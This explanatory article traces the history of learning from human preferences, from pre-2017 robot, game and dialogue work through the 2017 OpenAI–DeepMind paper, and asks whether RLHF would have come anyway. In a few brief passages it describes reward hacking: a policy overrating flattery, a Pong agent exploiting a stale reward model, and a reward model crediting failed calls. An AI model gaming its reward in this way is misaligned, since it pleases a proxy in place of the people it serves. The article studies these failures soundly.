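# Learning from human preferences at several AI labs, and whether the method would have come without the 2017 safety work

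## What preference-based fine-tuning is, and what counts as independent discovery

Preference-based fine-tuning means further training an already trained AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model toward the kind of answers people prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict people's choices. They then train the original model, by trial and error, to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Most widely used chatbots have had some training of this kind.

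In 2017, six researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in the safety of advanced AI published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" ("the 2017 paper"). By 2022, both companies were training language models on human preferences, as was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. The method may have spread from the 2017 paper, or several groups may already have been moving toward it and would have reached it without that paper. Deciding between these explanations requires an account of the method's parts, which have different histories, and a standard for when two discoveries count as the same.

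### The training pipeline

A language model first learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This stage of training, called pretraining, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make passages from a vast body of text as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model acquires linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and some capacity for reasoning during pretraining.

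The pretraining objective does not refer to a user. A pretrained model treats a question as the opening of a document, which might continue with a good answer, a wrong answer, or more questions from the same exam. The model has learned how likely each continuation is, but not which one the user wants, so it may well produce something else even when it could produce the right answer.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers by training on them with the same next-token objective. This teaches it to follow instructions and keep to a helpful style. Liu and colleagues see three limits to this method: good written answers are expensive, a fixed set of them does not keep up with changes in what users want, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy.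 People also tend to find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

Developers collect comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. In one example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. The label records only which answer the annotator chose, not why or how strongly they preferred it.

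The reward model turns these labels into a score. Engineers often take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and answer together. To fit r to the comparisons they need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

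P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also have given 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. The formula also assumes that a single scale of quality underlies everyone's choices, which is a considerable simplification because annotators disagree with one another.

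The last stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns through trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Researchers call the system's way of acting its policy, which here is the language model. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Left to itself this goes wrong. The reward model is an approximation from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that pursues the score alone will sooner or later find text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single answer y to a prompt x:

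penalized reward = r(x, y) − τ × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model (normally the supervised fine-tuned model the policy started from), and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers.

Suppose τ = 0.1 and the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to write the answer that scored 1.2. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, which leaves 1.13. If the reward model overrates a piece of empty flattery at 1.6, and the policy has become a thousand times as likely as the reference model to write it, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1000, or about 0.69, which leaves 0.91. The penalty therefore puts the flattery below the other answer, despite its higher raw score.

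Most early RLHF on language models used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which clips each update to keep the new policy close to the previous one. The KL penalty is a separate restraint that measures the policy's distance from the starting model over the whole run.

RLHF combines a reward model with reinforcement learning. Preference-based fine-tuning is the broader term, and it includes direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The vocabulary is recent, which complicates any search for earlier versions of the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The 2017 paper used that older name. According to the survey, the label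 RLHF dates only from 2021 and 2022.

### Ingredients that could arrive separately

In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes the method as a convergence of three areas: the long study of human preferences in philosophy, economics and psychology; the theory of optimal control and reinforcement learning; and modern deep learning. A finer division is more useful for working out who discovered what.

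| Ingredient | What a system looks like without it |
|---|---|
| A reward learned from human judgements | A programmer writes the reward by hand, or a person must score every attempt |
| Comparisons in place of ratings | People give marks, such as one to five stars, to single outputs |
| Deep networks | The score rests on a few features that the designer picked |
| Text as the domain | The learner is a robot, a simulated body or a game player |
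| The KL penalty | The policy is free to drift into text that the reward model overrates |
| A strong pretrained model | The policy must learn the task itself, and not just which outputs people like, from the reward |

A group can have one component of preference-based fine-tuning without the others. The Bradley–Terry formula predates deep learning by decades, and strong pretrained models came out of work on predicting text, which did not require any interest in human feedback. The discovery was arguably the combination, since training a weak language model with a learned reward doesn't show what the same reward would do with a strong one. But if so, it is harder to claim that any single paper "invented RLHF", including the 2017 paper, which used neither text nor a pretrained language model.

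### The theory of multiple discovery

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and many observers credited the method with turning language models into a mass product. Critics accused safety researchers of speeding up the race they feared, and defenders replied that others would soon have found the method anyway.

That reply is a claim about multiple discovery, in which two or more parties independently reach the same finding or invention. The telephone is the stock example, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed at the US patent office on the same day in February 1876. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), collected 148 such cases and concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Robert Merton, the founding figure in the sociology of science, had a list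 of 264 by 1961. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that the apparent one-offs are the cases that need explaining.

Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. With fewer investigators, he warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Historians seldom know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on it before a solution is likely within a given time. Merton added that a published finding can go unnoticed until somebody makes it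 again. An early paper that nobody took up is therefore rather weak evidence that a field was about to adopt the idea.

Others emphasize chance. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, recounts a model by the historian Derek de Solla Price in which 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. If the choices are random, about 368 apples are chosen by one man, about 264 by two or more, and about 368 by no one. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who assembled a list of 579 multiples, found that their frequencies fit this kind of distribution. He was interested in the apples left over, because if discovery depends on chance, some discoveries that are ripe do not get made.

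The most damaging criticism concerns the lists themselves. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had confused the genus with the individual. The telegraphs of Henry, Morse, Steinheil, and Cooke and Wheatstone shared a name but were different machines. Yehuda Elkana made a similar point about the conservation of energy, whose supposed co-discoverers had given different answers to different problems and looked alike only in hindsight. Don Patinkin, writing about the alleged forerunners of Keynes, wanted a precise definition of the discovery and evidence that the forerunner "really meant it", so that the idea was part of the work's central message and not a passing remark. All three objections, which Bikard reviews, apply with some force to RLHF. "Learning from human feedback", for example, is a generic term in Schmookler's sense.

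Patent lawyers have had the same dispute, with more at stake. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) argued that two or more teams develop nearly all significant technologies at about the same time. He gave two reasons that also apply well to machine learning. Demand for a product draws many people to the same problem, and when a supply constraint disappears, as when batteries suddenly get cheaper, several inventors can do what was impossible the year before. The arrival of strong pretrained language models looks like a change of the second kind. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, replying at IPWatchdog (2011), checked four of Lemley's 33 cases against the patents and accepted none of them. Their clearest example was James Watt's steam engine. A court had upheld Watt's patent despite an earlier one, so the two inventions were legally distinct, however similar their inventors' approaches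 were. But patent law is strict about when two inventions count as the same. For the question of delay, a near-equivalent may be enough, because a field that lacks one version of a tool will often make do with another.

Estimates of how often people independently make the same discovery or invention vary widely with the sample. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts and settles on roughly 2–3% of scientific papers. The figure was 2.9% in structural biology, where duplication is visible because teams deposit their protein models before publication. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea stays at 2–3% a year, it is more likely than not that nobody else will publish it within twenty years. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) gives a much higher rate. Of about 190 historically important inventions between 1800 and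 1970, 105 had several plausibly independent efforts behind them, and in 72 cases more than one of these succeeded or nearly did.

Importance probably explains most of the gap. More people work on a problem when they can see that it matters, and Clancy calculates that with a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, the probability that nobody finds the idea in twenty years drops to 12%. He thinks the ideas at risk of being missed are those that prove important only in retrospect. Potter is less worried because his list includes some of these ideas and still shows a high rate of multiple discovery, though he calls this weak evidence. For RLHF, a good deal therefore depends on whether people around 2017 could see that human preferences would matter for language models, or whether this became obvious only after someone had shown it.

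### Three tests of independence

Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, offered a way past the disputes over definition. He searched for pairs of papers that later scientists habitually cite side by side and found 10,927 of them, with measures of how similar the two papers in each pair are, so that other researchers can set their own threshold. This treats sameness as a matter of degree, which seems right. It is also a record of how a field shares out credit afterwards, and it cannot reveal whether one team had read the other's draft. For that one has to look at the individual case and ask:

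1. Did the authors know the 2017 paper?
2. Did they share staff with its authors?
3. What problem were they trying to solve?

Knowledge of the paper is the easiest criterion to check and the easiest to misread. Work from before 2017 passes automatically. In later work, a citation proves only that the authors knew of the paper by the time they wrote up their results. They may have cited it because they drew on it or merely because it reported a similar result. A missing citation proves even less, because everyone in the field reads preprints. If the authors did know the paper, what matters is whether they took something from it that they did not already have. Potter's history of vulcanized rubber gives a clear example of such borrowing. Thomas Hancock developed his own process, but apparently only after he had obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and worked backwards from it.

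Shared staff matter because people bring more than a paper contains. They know which settings failed, they may bring code, and, most importantly, they already believe that the method works. Two laboratories with an author in common are therefore not independent. The 2017 paper was a joint product of OpenAI and DeepMind, so the later adoption of preference learning at both companies cannot count as two discoveries without further evidence.

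The question about which problem a team was trying to solve takes up Elkana's and Patinkin's objections. Someone who trains a translation system on users' ratings to reduce its errors has a reason to continue whether or not anybody at OpenAI is thinking about the control of advanced AI. Such a motive is the best evidence that the work would have happened anyway, and it can count even when the researchers had read and cited the 2017 paper. But a team with a different aim may settle for a different method, such as star ratings or a reward that suits only translation, in which case it has independently discovered one or two of the ingredients rather than the whole pipeline.

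## Robots, games and dialogue systems that learned from human judgement before 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues did not present learning from human judgement as a new idea. They cited ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and several more on related problems. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Aaron Wilson and colleagues. The contribution they claimed was scaling the approach up to deep neural networks and much harder tasks.

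The remaining questions are how much of the later method these predecessors contained and whether the researchers behind them had their own reasons to pursue it.

### Live approval from a trainer

In the early 2000s Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO, and used other members' approval directly as its reward. Other researchers taught robotic dogs tricks with a method taken from animal trainers. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, trained a model to predict human approval. They called their framework TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement".

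Knox and Stone wanted people who understand a task to be able to speed up a machine's learning, even if they cannot program. Learning by trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, and failed attempts can be dangerous, as when a car learning to drive crashes into a barrier.

At each time step, a TAMER program predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of each available action a in the current state s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, Ĥ(s, a). The trainer watches on a screen and presses one key for approval or another for disapproval. When a signal h arrives, the program computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the weights of its linear model slightly to reduce it. If the trainer presses neither key, the program leaves the weights unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

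A reinforcement learner maximizes the sum of its future rewards, so it has to work out which of many past actions led to a reward that came much later. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences and uses each key press to judge the latest action directly. That turns the task into ordinary supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

Timing was also a problem, though a smaller one. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and in one of the two test tasks the program acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone therefore divided each signal among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one. For this task they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets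 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Human approval made programs learn much faster, but their final performance was no better. In Tetris, programs trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable method cleared 5 at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. A genetic algorithm eventually reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and learned almost nothing in the first 500. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 19 people trained programs that beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts. After that, a well-tuned version of the algorithm caught up.

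TAMER trained a predictor of human judgement eight years before the 2017 paper. But it needed a person to watch the program while it acted, which is practical only if the program learns within minutes. Christiano and colleagues likewise noted that people had used TAMER where a program could learn a good policy orders of magnitude faster than in the 2017 paper's tasks.

### Choosing the better of two attempts

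Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, working in France, designed their method with swarms of robots in mind. A designer can hardly write down a reward for a swarm, or demonstrate what every robot in it should do, but can often tell which of two attempts went better. In their 2011 method, the robot performs a behavior and an expert ranks it against the best one so far. The program uses these rankings to fit a function that estimates the value of a behavior, then uses the function to pick the next behavior to show. Their 2012 version chose which behaviors to show in order to learn more from each ranking, and about two dozen rankings were enough for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment. The group's later work allowed for mistakes by the expert.

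This loop already has the main structure of RLHF, with comparisons, a learned measure of value and a policy optimised to score well on it. But the expert had to watch whole attempts, which Christiano and colleagues estimated takes about ten times as much human time per judgement as watching short clips.

Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park took a different approach in the same year. They trained a policy on preferences between actions, such as turning left over turning right in a given state. People did not supply these preferences. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) pointed out that the method ranked actions by their payoffs and so needed a known reward function. Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth later worked with preferences between whole attempts. By 2016 they had a method for continuous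 actions, such as the torque on a joint, that did not need a model of how the environment responds.

Kaufmann and colleagues count these two 2011 papers as independent origins of the field. Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and one of the two papers, so he was partly judging his own work. But the papers appeared in the proceedings of the same conference, so neither group had probably built on the other's results. This looks like a real but loose case of multiple discovery. Schmookler would probably have objected that an expert's ranking of robot behaviors and a computed ranking of single actions have little in common beyond the word "preference".

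Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, started from the difficulty of demonstrating a task on a complex robot. They thought that short snippets would be easier for an expert to judge than whole solutions. Their program shows two short runs, i and j, that begin in the same state, and asks which is closer to the behavior the expert wants. They modeled the answer as follows:

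P(i preferred to j) = Φ((d(j) − d(i)) / σ)

Here d(i) is the average distance between run i and what the ideal policy would have done from the same starting point, σ is the amount of noise in the expert's answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If run i is closer to the ideal by 1 and σ is 1, the expert picks it 84% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives 73% for the same difference in scores. The two curves have much the same shape, and both give 50% when the options are equally good.

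Wilson and colleagues' program, though, learned a policy rather than a reward. It kept a sample of policies that could explain the answers so far and looked for the one that explained them best. It could also choose its questions, for example by asking about states where the plausible policies differed. In Mountain Car, it needed more than 500 random questions to match the result of 50 well-chosen ones. Choosing the questions made little difference in two of the other three tasks, including a two-link acrobat for which 25 random questions were enough.

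All the answers came from a program, which compared each run with a policy the researchers had designed by hand and answered with some random error. The experiments therefore measured how many answers the method needs if the judge behaves as the model assumes, but did not test whether people can judge a run of ten time steps. Christiano and colleagues adopted the short clips and showed them to real people.

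### Dialogue systems with a learned reward

Researchers had used reinforcement learning in dialogue systems since the late 1990s. In the usual design, one component interpreted what the user said, a dialogue manager decided what to do next (such as ask a question, confirm a detail or offer a restaurant), and another component put the decision into words. Only the dialogue manager learned from rewards. For a booking service, a designer can write the reward by hand, with points for success and a small deduction for every turn. The right reward is much less clear for a conversation with no definite goal.

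Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT met this problem when they tried to build an agent that listens attentively. They collected conversations between people, along with ratings, and Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) learned a reward from these in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (Sugiyama, 2016) describes the data. Ten listeners and 37 speakers held 1,259 conversations, and the researchers labeled each sentence with one of 32 acts, such as a greeting, a question or an expression of sympathy. Two annotators who had not taken part then rated every conversation from 1 to 7, according to whether they would have felt heard.

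Sugiyama and colleagues used only the order of the ratings, because a strict annotator may give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 6, even if both would rank the conversations the same way. They turned the ratings into pairs, which yielded 149,515 comparisons from 700 training sequences. Their algorithm assigns a reward to each step from one speaker's act to the next and uses these rewards to compute a total value for each conversation. It adjusts the rewards when the lower-rated conversation in a pair gets the higher value. They also considered Cheng's method, but thought it would be hard to use outside simulation because it would need so many judgements of pairs of single actions.

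The learned reward reproduced an annotator's ordering better than two rival algorithms did. Its correlation with the annotator was 0.200, close to the 0.211 between the two annotators, but that was a low standard because they hardly agreed with each other. On a subset of conversations that both had rated similarly, the annotators' correlation rose to 0.817, while the learned reward reached only 0.363. The evaluation used only recorded conversations, so nobody talked to the resulting system.

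In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), El Asri, Geist and colleagues preferred to use the ratings directly. They worked at the French telecom company Orange, the Canadian firm Maluuba and several French research institutions. They argued that scoring each dialogue once is less work than comparing pairs, and that a score implicitly compares a dialogue with all the others. The approach also suits a company that already has logs of its system, since an expert can score them afterwards. They criticized preference-based methods such as Akrour's for producing a policy rather than a reward, because a reward can carry over to new settings and lets a system keep learning.

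Their method is a form of linear regression. It describes each state of a dialogue by a list of features, and finds the weights θ that minimize

Σ (v_i − θ · μ(h_i))²

where v_i is the score of dialogue i and μ(h_i) is the sum of its features over all turns, with later turns counting for less. The reward of a single state is then the weighted sum of its features.

Users made appointments through a spoken dialogue system and rated 1,734 dialogues from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues used these ratings to build a formula that predicts a user's score from the number of turns, the speech recognizer's failures and confidence, and how well the system completed the task. They then used the formula, instead of people, to score the simulated dialogues from which they learned the reward and on which they tested the policy. With 1,500 training dialogues, the learned policy had a predicted score of 8.45,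 compared with 8.27 for a policy they had written by hand. The learned policy finished in 4.8 turns instead of 6.5, but its measure of task completion was 0.79 instead of 0.88. Real users might have accepted that trade, but El Asri and colleagues did not ask them. In July 2017 ResearchGate listed four citations of the paper, which was then about a year old, so the paper is weak evidence of where the field was heading.

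### Asking real users in Cambridge

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, came closest to the later pipeline, because their reward model and policy learned at the same time from people using the system. They ran a telephone service at the University of Cambridge that gave information on about 150 restaurants. Researchers usually trained such systems with paid users who had a set task, so that a program could check whether the call had succeeded. Su and colleagues wanted a system that could learn even though real callers do not say what their goal is, many will not stay on the line to give feedback, and paid users often answer carelessly.

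After every call, the system went through these steps:

1. A recurrent neural network condensed the dialogue into 64 numbers. The researchers had trained it on 8,565 earlier dialogues, without any ratings.
2. The reward model estimated the probability that the user would call the dialogue a success. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.
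3. If the probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", and added the answer to its data. Otherwise it relied on the prediction.
4. The policy received 20 points for a success and lost one point per turn. A successful call of five turns earned 15 points, and a failed one earned −5.

The limits in step 3 were wider during the first 50 calls, so that the system asked more often at the start.

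Su and colleagues trained three policies on up to 850 dialogues each. Each policy needed about 150 answers from users, less than a fifth as many as a comparison system that asked after every call and treated each answer as correct. Between dialogues 500 and 850, users reported success in 90.9% of calls with the researchers' system and 87.1% with the comparison system. The researchers attribute the difference to their model's allowance for unreliable answers, which seems plausible.

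The reward model often missed failed dialogues, a weakness that would become familiar in later work. Across the three runs, the system relied on the model's judgement for 2,096 dialogues instead of asking the user. Users considered 204 of these to be failures, but the model identified only 52% of them, so the policy was rewarded for about a hundred failed calls. Most calls succeeded by then, and the model had been trained on few examples of failure.

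Su and colleagues wrote that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores, and cited Cheng and Sugiyama, but they considered it too costly to have users rank pairs of dialogues. They mistakenly believed that Sugiyama's users had done so, but those pairs came from ratings. A caller has also had only one conversation, and so has nothing to compare it with. In 2016, then, a leading dialogue group considered comparisons and chose a yes-or-no question instead.

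### Written feedback at Facebook

The dialogue systems at NTT, Orange and Cambridge all learned to choose among a small set of moves. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) at Facebook's AI research laboratory instead trained a neural network to produce an answer directly from a question. They objected that developers trained chatbots on a fixed dataset and then released them to users who talked differently. They wanted a bot that kept learning from its conversations.

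Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote 1,000 questions about films for an initial round of supervised training. The bot then answered 10,000 more, and workers replied to each answer in their own words. When the bot gave "fantasy" as the writer of *Coraline*, for instance, the worker explained that this was a genre and suggested two names.

Li and colleagues tried two ways to learn from a teacher's feedback. One was to train the network to repeat the answers that had earned a reward. The other, forward prediction, used no numerical rewards. It trained the network to predict the teacher's reply to an answer, which it can only do well if it learns which answers are right.

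| Training after the first 1,000 questions | Correct answers on about 8,000 test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| Repeating rewarded answers | 37.5% |
| Predicting the teacher's reply | 35.8% |
| Both | 44.1% |

Chatbot developers later settled on the same order, training on human feedback after a supervised stage. But the researchers in this experiment computed the rewards by checking the bot's answers against the known ones, instead of getting them from people. The workers also saw the correct answer before they wrote their replies, so the feedback taught the network facts about films rather than what people like. Forward prediction was also unstable. In a simulation with questions about very short stories, accuracy reached 100% and then dropped to 30% in the next round, because the network had become so good that it received too few negative replies.

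### What these systems had in common and what they lacked

None of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper took part in this work, and its motives were practical. Trials were expensive, robots were hard to program, conversations lacked a clear goal, and callers gave careless answers. People had reasons to continue the work whether or not anyone was worried about advanced AI. However, this was a small literature whose authors read one another, so it does not amount to half a dozen separate discoveries. Wilson's group cited both Akrour and Cheng, El Asri's cited Akrour, and Su's cited Cheng and Sugiyama.

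The ingredients were spread unevenly across it:

| Work | Learned a reward or value from judgements | Comparisons | Neural networks | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Akrour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wilson and colleagues | No, inferred the policy directly | Yes, from a simulated judge | No | No |
| Sugiyama and colleagues | Yes | Yes, computed from ratings | No | Labels for dialogue acts |
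| El Asri and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Choice among dialogue moves |
| Su and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, to condense dialogues | Choice among 20 actions |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Choice among candidate answers |

Nobody on this list had combined human judgements with deep reinforcement learning on a hard task. The largest policy in Wilson's experiments had 100 parameters, and El Asri's dialogues had about 80 possible states on average. Systems this small need little experience to learn, so a person can supply much of the feedback. Deep reinforcement learning could take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered it impractical to have people reward all of that directly. This made a learned reward, which had been useful in the earlier work, nearly necessary for deep networks.

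The other gap was in generating language. The Cambridge system filled in templates, so its reward model could detect that a caller had got the phone number but could not affect how the system phrased it. Sugiyama's algorithm could favor a question over an expression of sympathy, but other software would have had to write the question. Translation researchers had models that wrote whole sentences but were only beginning to train them on ratings. A KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, was also of little use without a strong pretrained model. Of the dialogue systems here, only Facebook's started from a network that could already do the task at all, and that network got two-thirds of the questions wrong.

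## The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind

The people who trained robots and telephone services on human judgement wanted to improve those systems. Paul Christiano came to much the same idea because he was worried about AI systems that did not yet exist. He first wrote about it in 2015, while he was a doctoral student in learning theory.

### How the project began

In an early essay, *Approval directed agents*, Christiano observed that most thinking about AI safety assumed machines with goals and asked how to make those goals agreeable to people. He proposed a machine that instead chooses each action by estimating how a person would rate it. Knox and Stone's TAMER programs had done nearly this since 2009, to save training time in games such as Tetris. Christiano, however, wanted methods that would make a system more helpful as it became more capable, and in *Concrete approval-directed agents*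 he looked for them on the assumption that a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm was available. He later told the interviewer Daniel Filan he guessed that the risk of failing to make AI systems try to do what people want makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to explain why he had worked on RLHF and to answer critics who thought the work had done harm. He considered human evaluation the simplest plausible basis for controlling advanced AI, but he expected simple versions of it to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was more interested in remedies, such as giving the human judges AI assistants, but all of these also required a machine to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the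 machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, as did many AI safety researchers. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection.

This is one man's memory of private conversations, but it fits the published record fairly well. For example, the Cambridge dialogue group had thought that having users rank pairs of dialogues was too costly.

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback, in which a program stands in for the human judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people immediately would be more compelling. This was good advice, since Wilson's group had already done the simulated version in 2012. OpenAI announced the results on June 13, 2017, so the project took less than six months.

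Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, did the work at OpenAI but had moved to Google Brain by the time of the conference version. Amodei and Christiano had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 list of ways machine learning systems might go wrong.

Christiano and colleagues stated their safety motive on the first page. A designer who writes a simple reward for a complicated task, they wrote, will often get a system that earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. They connected this problem to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell titled "Should we fear supersmart robots?", and "Concrete Problems". OpenAI's announcement, *Learning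 from human preferences* (2017), presented the work as a step towards safe AI and named DeepMind's safety team as the partner. However, most of the paper makes a practical case that a reader with no interest in these concerns could accept. Its opening examples are a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg.

### Acting, comparing and fitting

The method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, through three processes that run at the same time:

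1. The policy plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of short clips from this behavior and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices.

None of the processes waits for the others, so the policy can train for hundreds of hours of simulated time while a person answers a question every few seconds.

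The clips lasted between one and two seconds. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, so cutting the length further saved little effort. Above a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and they tried to pick the shortest length at which this was true. The person could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", which made the program discard the pair.

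The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these numbers. The difference between two scores then gives the probability of each choice through the Bradley–Terry formula, with one change. Because people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random:

P(person picks clip 1) = 0.9 × P_BT + 0.05

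Here P_BT is the probability from the ordinary formula. Suppose clip 1 scores 10 points more than clip 2 and the person picks clip 2 by mistake. Under the ordinary formula, this choice has a probability of about 0.00005 and gives a loss of 10, which would change the reward model drastically. With the allowance for error, the probability is 0.05 and the loss is 3.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the policy received a normalized average of their predictions. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the program drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept the ones on which the three networks disagreed most. If they put the chance that clip 1 wins at 90%, 50% and 10%, the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three put it at 50%, they rate the clips about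 equally good, and the program is less likely to ask about them. The researchers admitted that this rule was crude, and in some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

The researchers kept collecting comparisons throughout training, because a policy that improves reaches situations that were not in the reward model's training data. When they used only comparisons collected at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A KL penalty would have helped little without a competent starting model, so they relied on new comparisons to correct the reward model's mistakes.

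### Results on robots and games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure its performance. To remove indirect clues about the reward, they also blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games and removed the rule that ended an attempt when a robot fell over, since an early ending would have signaled that falling was bad.

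On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as answers from a program that knew the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, the learned reward led to slightly better results than the true one. The researchers suggested that this was because the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success, and so guided the policy earlier. Human answers also worked better than simulated ones for Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to favor clips in which it stood upright.

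The Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and training on them usually worked about as well as training on the simulated judge's answers, or slightly worse. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the policy improved a good deal but didn't match it with any number of simulated answers they tried. The Breakout score reached 20, or 50 with enough labels. In Qbert, a policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds from that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the standard algorithm seldom passed another car by chance and so had little to learn from. Human feedback beat it because people also gave the policy credit for getting closer to passing.

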